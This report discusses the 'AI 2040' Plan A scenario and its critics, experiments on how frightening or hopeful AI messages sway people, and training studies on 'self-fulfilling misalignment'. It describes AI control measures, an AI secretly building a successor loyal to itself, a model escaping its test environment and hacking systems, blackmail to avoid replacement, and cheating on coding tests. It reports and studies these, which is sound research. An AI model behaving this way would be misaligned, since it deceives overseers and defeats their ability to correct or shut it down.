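In the story, most of the world has joined the agreement by the end of 2029, under a body called the Consortium. In 2030 research starts again under four principles: buy time, make research transparent, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible.

Transparency is the most unusual of these principles. Companies publish how they train their models and what they are doing in their research clusters. Customers' conversations stay private, and companies may keep their model weights secret. Outsiders can then look for dangerous practices, and training a hidden loyalty into a model becomes very hard. Competitors can also copy the best methods, so dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The third principle therefore follows largely from the first two.

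A drawback of publishing everything is that secret projects can read the methods too. The Consortium tries to limit the damage by making progress depend more on large amounts of computing power and less on clever algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

That choice creates another danger. By 2034 the world in the story has 60 billion H100-equivalents, more than 200 times the total implied for the first year. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this accumulated hardware "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed then, a new race would be much faster than the one it had prevented. If Larsen's ratio also holds in the other direction, even ten times as much computing power would make the explosion about six times faster.

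The team's answer is mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, each within reach of the rival's forces. If the deal breaks down, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese computers, and China destroys them before they can be captured. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. This returns the world to roughly the computing power it had before the deal, with attacks on computers rather than cities.

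*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed an earlier form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that bids aggressively for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage it. Under Plan A, both sides agree on the threat in advance and locate data centres so that it can be carried out. Buterin thinks this is better than arrangements that let a few governments cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves, because whoever triggers the destruction also loses computing power. Plan A also requires Canada to host thousands of Chinese data centres because the country is an easy target. One critic whom Zvi quotes can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing, however good the economics. The team may have come to see this difficulty too, since its September summary for policymakers describes the mechanism more simply, as self-destruct switches.

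### From the pause to the handover

AI improves under a shared ceiling until 2035, when it matches the top human experts in every field and the Consortium stops raising the ceiling. At this stage the story relies on control, meaning security that should hold even if the AIs are misaligned. The AIs run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

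The world uses the pause to put enormous numbers of these expert AIs to work on alignment. The AIs may not be trustworthy, so people first have to get enough honest work out of them to build more reliable successors. By 2038 alignment has become a science. Regulators relax the limits in 2040, and people hand over institutions and equipment to the AIs until they can no longer shut the AIs down. Alexander describes AIs that control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for a coup leader, while human governments continue to make policy.

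The date is flexible. Alexander writes that the explosion begins soon after the handover only to keep the story moving, and that if the AIs ask for time until 2100, people should give it to them. Kokotajlo says the pause can last indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. But both men think agreements break down over time. Alexander's examples are the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the New START arms treaty, which expired in 2026. An indefinite pause would require the deal to last much longer than its designers expect.

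### Growth, dividends and jobs

The plan slows AI research, but the economy in the story still grows faster than any in history. Hamamoto gives these figures, in 2025 dollars, from the version he read in October 2026.

| Measure | Early in the story | Later in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labour, by value, that AIs and robots do | About 20% in 2032 | About 85% in 2035 |
| Yearly dividend for each American adult | $45,000 in 2032 | About $1 million in 2035 |
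| Average dividend outside the United States | $1,200 in 2032 | $9,000 in 2035 |
| Employment rate | 52% in 2033 | 17% in 2038 |

The US economy grows by about 50% in 2032, compared with its usual 3% or so. The figures have changed between versions and retellings. Rodriguez and Cox give growth of about 85% in 2032–33, with only 8% of Americans still in work by 2036–37. The government pays the dividend from permit fees for computers and robots. A million dollars won't buy everything people might expect, because land stays scarce and gets more expensive while manufactured goods become very cheap.

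James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50% growth in one year, and calls the idea "science fantasy". Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* labels as extreme a case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and even that goes well beyond mainstream forecasts. The AI Futures Project says it is confident only in the broad picture of an economic transformation. Zvi thinks the plan's growth figures are too optimistic but that the plan doesn't depend on them, which seems mostly right. A slower-growing economy would have less to pay out, but it would probably also lose jobs more slowly.

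The plan's distribution of money deserves more criticism than its growth rate. An American receives about 38 times as much as the average person elsewhere in 2032, and about 111 times in 2035. The team calls the small foreign dividend a concession to political reality and doesn't consider it fair. The concession may be realistic, but the plan already assumes that America will be unusually wise, so it could also have assumed more generosity.

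### Scenario scrutiny and the other plans

The team wrote Plan A as a story because of a test it calls scenario scrutiny, in which someone who proposes a policy tries to write a detailed and plausible story where it succeeds. Often they can't, or they discover side effects that the proposal didn't mention. For example, someone who proposes that the United States and China agree to slow down has to explain where the chips are, what happens to the ones nobody can find, and who could cheat first if the agreement fails. The odd arrangement in Canada and Mongolia is the team's answer to the last question.

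Passing the test shows only that a plan contains no obvious contradiction. It doesn't make the plan likely, since every added detail is one more thing that has to happen. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that a scenario locks in its assumptions and looks more coherent than it is. Rival scenarios are probably the best remedy, and Larsen has asked other people to write them, including for plans his team considers worse.

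*AI 2040* sketches four alternatives that America might choose in 2029. In a supplement, Eli Lifland estimated how most of them would turn out if governments tried them from that year. The table gives his median estimates, as Hamamoto reports them, and the range of odds five of the authors gave that each plan would happen.

| Plan | What America does | No AI takeover | Great future | Odds of happening |
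|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China and opens up research | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's programme and spends the lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Seeks an indefinite worldwide halt | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

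A variant of Plan C with domestic regulation does slightly better than plain C. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and his colleagues disagree widely. Estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). They agree that D is the most likely path, which is close to saying that the world is already on it.

Even if Plan A is carried out, Lifland gives a 30% chance that people keep control of AI but still don't get a great future. This is the middle ground that MacAskill and Assadi criticize others for neglecting. Assuming a great future requires avoiding a takeover, the chance of a great future once takeover is avoided is 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D. Most of Plan A's advantage therefore comes from preventing takeover, and a smaller part comes from what people do afterwards.

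You can't tell from the table that Plan A is better than S, and the AI Futures Project is least sure of this comparison. It is sympathetic to a halt and grants that a simpler agreement would be harder to bungle. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted an agreement of this type, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while people kept using today's safe applications. The AI Futures Project expects such a halt to collapse within about a decade, with less progress on alignment than under Plan A. Yet Plan A needs its own agreement to last from 2029 to 2040. For that agreement to be more durable than a halt, people would have to support it because it was making them rich, and they may not feel that it is if they have also lost their jobs.

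Nate Soares of MIRI calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He values the plan because attempting it might produce evidence frightening enough to make governments switch to Plan S.

### Too many unlikely steps

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recalls first thinking that the plan needed too many improbable things to go right. If a plan needed five independent steps to go right, and each had a 60% chance, it would succeed about 8% of the time. Hobbhahn then decided that needing so much to go right reflected the difficulty of the problem, and that he knew of no better plan.

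A low chance of adoption is a weak reason not to recommend a plan. By Lifland's estimates, making Plan A ten percentage points more likely and Plan D ten points less likely would raise the overall chance of a great future by 3.2 points and lower the chance of a takeover by 4.7 points. Greenblatt adds that a partial or clumsy version of Plan A would still help, because much of the benefit comes from verification and transparency.

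The reply fails if half-finished attempts leave the world worse off. A deal that collapsed in 2034, before the destruction scheme was built, would leave all the dry tinder in place. Plan B has a similar weakness, since a government could carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. Verification only lets each side see what the other is doing. An Algorism essay calls the plan the best blueprint so far but argues that its weakest link is conduct, not technology.

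### A success that sounds bleak

Some readers would not want to live in the future that the plan calls a success. Pethokoukis asks whether people would accept such a collapse in employment. Kokotajlo himself describes the period as bewildering and scary, though possibly good, and expects existing political factions to disappear and many ideologies to fade. He puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A, and compares taking that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. The story ends with people giving up the power to switch AI off.

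He defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse. He forecasts that AI will take most of the jobs anyway, and that without a plan people also face a much higher chance of dying or living under whoever controls the machines. Alexander thinks the slow path is rich enough to satisfy even accelerationists, with cures for cancer by 2035. These replies work for readers who believe superintelligence is coming, but they compare the plan only with other ways of getting there, so they don't address people who would rather never hand over control. Ngo would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story, and Zvi says the authors would too.

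In an exchange that Zvi reprints, Naam accepts that the team wants to prevent authoritarianism, but he calls its controls on computing profoundly authoritarian and thinks they violate the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. The team replied to similar criticism from Krier that Plan A doesn't nationalise AI companies, and that the government already has strong powers over them, which transparency would let the public see. The plan would produce something like the plural world that Naam wants, with dozens of companies at the frontier, but he objects, correctly, that a central authority would set the ceiling for all of them.

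### Whether physical limits defeat the premise

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, George Hotz (geohot, 2026), a programmer whose company makes driver-assistance hardware, argues that intelligence is a bottleneck for only a few things. A factory takes three months to make a chip, with little human involvement, and a ship from China takes three weeks regardless of how intelligent the customer is. Suppliers send the wrong part, and chips warp in the oven. If extra intelligence can't speed up these processes, he argues, there will be no sudden takeoff, and the Consortium will be a world government that confiscates people's computers for no benefit. He proposes "Plan L", for local, in which everyone owns an AI that always obeys them, even when they want help with a crime.

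Hotz's examples are strong evidence against 50% growth, because building robots and factories means waiting for parts, but weaker evidence against the danger the plan addresses. In the team's default forecast, AI software research goes from five times today's speed in early 2030 to 10,000 times in early 2031, and much of that work could run on chips that companies already own. Naam objects more directly that returns to AI research diminish so steeply that software alone is unlikely to produce an explosion. This dispute is less settled than the one about shipping, because Larsen admits that the current rate of software progress is a major uncertainty in the team's model.

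Both sides recognise that the right policy depends on what kind of technology AI is. Plan A imposes severe restrictions to prevent something that would never happen if AI is a normal technology, but muddling through is reckless if superintelligence is due around 2030. Buterin doesn't know which view is right, so he suggests that the two camps agree now on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or an extreme pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Sceptics could sign because they expect the triggers never to occur. Zvi likes the idea but asks who would honour it, since the AI industry has passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation. A takeover might also come before mass unemployment does.

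### Who decides in Plan A

In the story, the US president and the Chinese leadership make the central choice, so most of humanity would live under a settlement that others had negotiated. Other countries join afterwards as what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and some of the wealth. The agreement gives 35% of computing power and robots to America, 20% to China and 45% to everyone else, mainly nuclear powers and countries that have data centres or make chips.

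Americans vote in the 2028 election, one year before the deal and twelve years before the handover. A president who wins an election about AI has a mandate to act on it, but it is much harder to argue that the same vote authorises a permanent transfer of power to machines in 2040. The public also relies on AI to judge the plan. Alexander describes how trustworthy AI forecasters would persuade voters and politicians that the recommended policies will go well. People will choose better than they do now if the forecasters are as good as he hopes. Otherwise, they will have consented on the basis of bad advice from AIs with a stake in the outcome.

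Plan A's most lasting decisions get the least prominence. Alexander says the team moved its discussion of how to divide up the galaxies from the main text to the epilogue and a supplement because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find the subject too strange. That is sensible advocacy, but someone who endorses Plan A after reading only the main story may not realise how much would follow from it. Larsen acknowledges that the team feels especially unsure about the plan for American government during the transition, and has asked for better proposals.

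One commenter on the announcement doubted that politicians would adopt the team's view of AI as a race to superintelligence. If they did, he thought, they would be unlikely to leave something so dangerous in private hands, and a candidate who promised to take over the AI companies would beat one who promised a treaty.

### The talks of September and November 2026

At a summit in Washington on September 25, 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they would use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They made no binding agreement. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the two governments would discuss how to notify each other of incidents, and that Trump wanted to leave regulation of advanced AI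 "exactly where it is".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls minimum guardrails. They discussed superintelligence without defining it. Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows how far apart the leaders remained. The next day, the US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would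 work.

| Plan A's first year | The talks so far |
|---|---|
| Both countries declare and trace their AI chips | The US restricts chip exports; no joint register |
| Inspectors visit each other's data centres | A dialogue and a proposed way to report incidents |
| All new training stops | Unspecified "minimum guardrails" |
| Devices check that nobody is cheating | A promise about military decisions, with no stated way to check it |

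Plan A begins with what is easiest to check, the number and location of chips in large buildings. The two leaders have begun with AI in weapons, which is much harder to check, and Harack singles it out as an area where verification faces severe political obstacles. A promise to keep humans involved may still have value as a shared norm, and an incident channel could build working contacts between officials. Those contacts could be a first step toward what Kokotajlo imagines, hundreds of officials in constant touch, something like the wartime cooperation between America and the Soviet Union. But neither measure slows AI down or lets one country see what the other is training.

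*AI 2040* puts its deal in 2029, so the absence of one in 2026 doesn't count against it. The story assumes that AI research will become fully automatic in 2030 unless somebody intervenes, which means a 2029 deal comes just in time. But the same team's November forecast puts full automation in 2027. If that forecast is right, the story's president proposes the deal about two years too late.

The team has already changed its advice about where to start. In August it suggested that America regulate its own companies first and seek a treaty afterwards. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so slowing American companies would slow them too. On September 30, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies spend around half of their computing power on AI research, and recommended cutting that to about 10%, which Congress could require without waiting for China to agree.

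## How dark and hopeful messages affect people

Hans Jonas wanted people to let themselves fear distant harms, while Dario Amodei thought fear alone wouldn't get them through a dangerous transition. Both made claims about how people respond to messages, which researchers can test by giving different messages to randomly assigned groups and comparing what they believe, support and do. A message often affects these three things differently, and one that gets people talking about a danger may not get them to act.

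### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Scholars in the present-harms camp call talk of extinction a distraction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups.

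The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment it rose slightly, by 0.18 points. The best evidence that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms comes from the second experiment, where those who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment. People in that experiment thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

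This is good evidence that individuals can worry about both. But critics such as James O'Sullivan are also complaining about institutions, and parliaments have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, distinguishes between individuals and institutions and treats the effects on funding and regulatory attention as an open question.

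### What a frightening text or talk changes

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether human-like wording changes readers' opinions of AI. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI, either with human-like language (a model "thinks") or without it, and the wording made little or no difference. To check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks.

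After reading the Doomsday packet, people had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change is very strong, since their answers were about 147,000 times as likely if the packet had changed views as if it hadn't. For the second, the ratio was about 37. Their views on whether AI would replace workers barely changed. Surprisingly for a packet about catastrophe, the result on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive.

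The finding about safety testing is weaker than it looks from the ratio. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so some of the change in answers may come from the change in questions. They did ask about AI's effect on society in the same words both times.

A talk can also raise people's estimates of the danger. In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections raised by the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5%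 to 56.9%.

Most of the audience (61%) didn't change their estimates. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers may be easier to persuade because they haven't heard the counterarguments, or experts may have already made up their minds, but ten experts are too few to tell.

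The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, and many already thought extinction about as likely as not. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote it. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Still, the study shows that an hour of argument can shift an interested audience's estimates by a few points, at least immediately afterwards.

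### Support for regulation and a pause

Raising alarm helps campaigners only if people then support a remedy. A master's student at Oxford tested this by giving 1,200 Americans one of three articles on catastrophic AI risks, or no article. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risks, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised people's sense of danger the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, and they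 found the article more credible. The student wrote only one article for each tone, so a difference other than tone could explain the results. The student also warned that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

Good news about the technology itself may have the opposite effect. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's impact on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that impact, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI.

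These two results are compatible because "hopeful" means something different in each. The Oxford article offered hope that people could control a danger, while Brodeur and colleagues' positive messages suggested that AI was already doing good. Amodei's and Altman's visions of abundance contain some of both kinds of message, so their effect on support for regulation is hard to predict. A campaigner who wants regulation would do better to write hopefully about regulation than about AI.

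### Making the danger personal

Some campaigners think extinction is the wrong subject for most audiences. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They think AI 2027 is less effective because its accelerating progress feels unrealistic to readers who lack an intuition for exponential growth.

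They then asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

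This method ranks messages against one another. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people to act, and without a control group nobody can tell whether the extinction messages had any effect. People also aren't very good at predicting what will make them act. The ranking is still useful to a campaigner buying one advertisement. It is less useful to someone who wants a treaty on superintelligence, because people worried about jobs may be satisfied by a retraining programme. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for wider regulation, but their experiment didn't test this.

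In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested a message that combines present and future dangers. Its focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions on dials as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. It starts with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children. It then describes an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It turns to future catastrophe last. Focus groups can identify a promising message, but a randomised test would be needed to show whether it changes anyone's mind.

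A more elaborate approach puts the audience into the story. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers built an AI system that helps people write about how their own lives might go under a different policy. They compared this with reading an expert's story on the same topic, and with using the system to write about something unrelated. The two policy topics were cuts or other changes to science funding, and protecting satellites from hackers.

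| Topic | Participants | Effect compared with the expert's story | Effect compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 1,007 | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellite cybersecurity | 894 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's attitudes normally vary. By the usual conventions in psychology, the effect for satellites is medium-sized and the one for science funding is very small. The gap may be because few people have firm opinions about satellite security. The same may be true of AI takeover, and if so, a personal story could strongly affect attitudes to it. But the method can also be used to argue against caution. An accelerationist could use it to help people write about a parent who would have lived if a cure had not been delayed.

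### Doom and gloom in 63 countries

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether frightening people works, and they have run much larger tests. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 kinds of message among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One kind, a "doom and gloom" message, described the consequences of climate change to provoke negative emotions. The control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

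Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could do a tedious task to plant up to eight real trees through a charity, one for each page they completed. Each page had 60 numbers, and they had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

| Outcome | Best result of any message | Result of the gloomy message |
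|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | +2.3%, from making it feel close | A smaller rise, or none |
| Support for climate policy | +2.6%, from writing a letter to a child of the future | A smaller rise or none overall, and a fall among people with low to moderate belief |
| Willingness to share the post | +12.1%, from the gloomy message | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | No message beat the control | Fewer trees |

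The gloomy message was the best of the 11 at getting people to share a post, even among sceptics, but it reduced the one outcome that took real effort. It also lowered support for climate policy among people who were not already fairly convinced. If AI warnings work the same way, the number of readers would be a poor measure of a scenario's success, because it could reach millions, as AI 2027 has, without making them more willing to do something difficult.

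Gloom may have reduced tree planting by making people feel that a few trees are pointless. But the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to get through, so participants may have run out of patience before they reached the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each message took, five of the 11 messages increased planting, but the gloomy one did not.

Expert intuition is not much help in predicting how these messages affect people. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted the results for the American participants. The academics were more accurate than the public on beliefs and policy support, but on tree planting neither group was more accurate than a simple guess that the messages would have no effect.

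### Imagining an ideal society

The gloomy message described a future to people, but other researchers have asked people to imagine one themselves. Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018), in *Functions of Utopia*, found that people who had thought about an ideal society were more willing to criticise their own and to work for change. Their third study suggests that this effect depends on mental contrasting, in which people first imagine the ideal and then compare present society with it.

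Utopias can also make people passive. The sociologist Ruth Levitas distinguished utopias that motivate change or criticism from those that compensate people for a bad present by offering a pleasant escape. Someone who reads about the end of cancer and feels better about the world may have less reason to act.

The kind of utopia also matters. In a later comparison, Fernando and colleagues found that a green utopia, where people live in harmony with nature, motivated people to work for change more than a science-fiction utopia built on advanced technology. This may be because a green society requires effort from its citizens, whereas people can leave the work of building a technological one to engineers. The futures that AI companies describe look much more like the science-fiction utopia.

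Two experiments in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) directly compared the effects of imagining a utopia and a dystopia. About 850 Americans who accepted that people contribute to climate change took part. Some spent at least three minutes describing a future in which people had dealt with climate change, and others described one in which they hadn't. All then rated how likely they were to protest, vote, donate, sign petitions or save energy to help the climate. The second experiment added a group who thought about the climate as it is now.

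| What people imagined | Intention to act, first experiment (1–7) | Intention to act, second experiment (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A good future | 4.01 | 3.62 |
| A bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 |
| The present | – | 3.93 |
| Nothing | 3.63 | 3.35 |

Utopia did better in the first experiment and dystopia in the second. But people who thought about the present had almost the same intentions as people who imagined disaster, so much of the benefit of a dark story may come from getting people to think about the problem at all.

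Daysh and colleagues conclude that utopian thinking encourages action by raising hope, and that dystopian thinking can do so by raising fear. In the second experiment, the good future also reduced fear and the bad one reduced hope, so each weakened one emotion linked to action while raising the other. Fear correlated more strongly than hope with the intention to act in both experiments (0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.23 and 0.18). But the researchers measured emotions and intentions at the same time, so they can't show that either emotion caused the intentions. People who already planned to protest may be more afraid because they follow the subject closely.

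### Officials, engineers and the months afterwards

Nearly all of these researchers measured people's responses within minutes of showing them a message. A shift of a quarter of a point might fade by the next day, or it might grow if people keep hearing the same story in the news, in films and from friends. Surveying the same people repeatedly over several months could show which happens.

The participants were also mostly members of the public, who don't decide whether to train the next model. In late 2021, however, researchers working with an AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States with information about AI and an invitation to a webinar. Some emails emphasised a story and others expert information. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories mattered as much as expertise. That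 is a reason to take narratives seriously as a political tool, but getting a legislator's attention is much easier than getting a vote, and the experiment didn't compare fearful messages with hopeful ones.

AI engineers and executives are a harder audience to study. The committee members who vote on Agent-4 in AI 2027 know far more about it than any survey participant does. The closest evidence about such people comes from the self-described experts at Harvard, and it gives little support to the idea that a dark story would change the vote.

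The climate results may not carry over to AI either. Average belief in climate change in the 63 countries was already about 86%, and most people know of something they can do about it, such as eating less meat. Far fewer people are sure that AI might take over, and there is no similarly obvious action they can take. Since the gloomy climate message reduced support for policy among the less convinced, a gloomy message about AI might backfire more. The Oxford results suggest the opposite, since the frightening article increased support for a pause. A large experiment that tested AI warnings on believers and sceptics separately, and then asked them to do something that took effort, would show which is right.

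## How stories about AI affect AI systems

Language models are trained on many of the same stories about AI that people read. These can include science fiction, news reports, safety research, AI 2027 and arguments about them. A frightening scenario might therefore change how AI systems behave, as well as what people think of them.

Developers train a model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in its training text. In midtraining, developers continue this training on a smaller, selected set of texts. In post-training, they turn the result, called a base model, into a useful assistant by giving it examples of good answers and rewarding the answers they prefer.

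In 2025 the AI researcher Alex Turner coined the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the hypothesis that models behave worse because their training text describes AI behaving badly. To predict text well, a model has to predict how people and characters of many kinds would act. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to imitate a large cast of characters, or personas, and post-training as assembling the assistant from parts of them. If most AI characters in the text deceive people and resist being switched off, the assistant may inherit some of that behaviour.

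### Training models on good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, which is small by current standards. Each learned from about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The four main training mixes differed only in their text about AI:

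- The baseline model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed text about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It caught about 9% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with other text.
- A third model learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents in which an AI misbehaves. These made up about 1% of the total.
- A fourth learned from ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents in which an AI behaves well.

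The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each described an AI in a high-stakes situation and explained why it chose one action over another.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The misaligned option always offered an advantage, such as more resources or escape from a shutdown. Another AI model wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. One question puts the model in Agent-4's position in AI 2027, where it can build a successor that follows the developers' goals or one that secretly follows the model's.

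The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to see whether any effect carried over to situations the documents hadn't covered. They also trained models that received the synthetic documents only during midtraining. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The figures for the post-trained models come from tests that included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

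| Text about AI | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, covered questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad examples in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
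| Good examples in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% | 13% |

Good examples helped by far the most, and the benefit carried over to the held-out questions. Bad examples throughout training raised the base model's rate by only six points on the covered questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. Filtering helped on both sets, but the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, hopeful as well as frightening, so the improvement can't be attributed to removing dark stories alone.

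The result after post-training doesn't fit the hypothesis well. All the models went through the same post-training, but the one that had received bad examples throughout ended up better than the baseline, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they suggest that a model with plenty of examples of bad behaviour may represent that behaviour more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. The model given bad examples throughout had already started to improve during midtraining, while it was still receiving them.

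Bad examples can still be harmful. The models that received them only in midtraining did much worse on both sets of questions, and remained worse than the baseline after post-training, even though they had received less than a tenth as much of this text. The timing of dark material in training may therefore matter more than its amount.

These small models answered two-option questions, and a model that picks the right letter might still act differently when it has real tools and a long task. The good examples also closely resembled the test. Tice and colleagues trained each mix once, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use to teach models to reason. In this method, a model tries many answers and developers reward the successful ones.

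### OpenAI's larger test

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI tried the same documents on a more capable model, the size of its o4-mini. It compared three runs. In midtraining, one received 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another received the same number about misbehaving AIs, and the third skipped this step. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out its usual safety training because that could have hidden the effect of the documents.

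On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the models with good examples did best and those with bad examples did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out questions.

In more realistic tests, the order did not hold. OpenAI tested the models in conversation for deception, harmful advice, willingness to sabotage oversight, and compliance with its published rules for model behaviour. The model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same. The model trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped simply by making alignment more prominent, however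 the AI in them behaved.

OpenAI also tested the models as agents, for example by giving them coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three models' results were indistinguishable.

This counts substantially against the idea that a company can align a model by training it on stories, but it is one experiment with one set of documents. OpenAI calls its results preliminary. It notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that the documents might have had a more lasting effect if the model had received them earlier.

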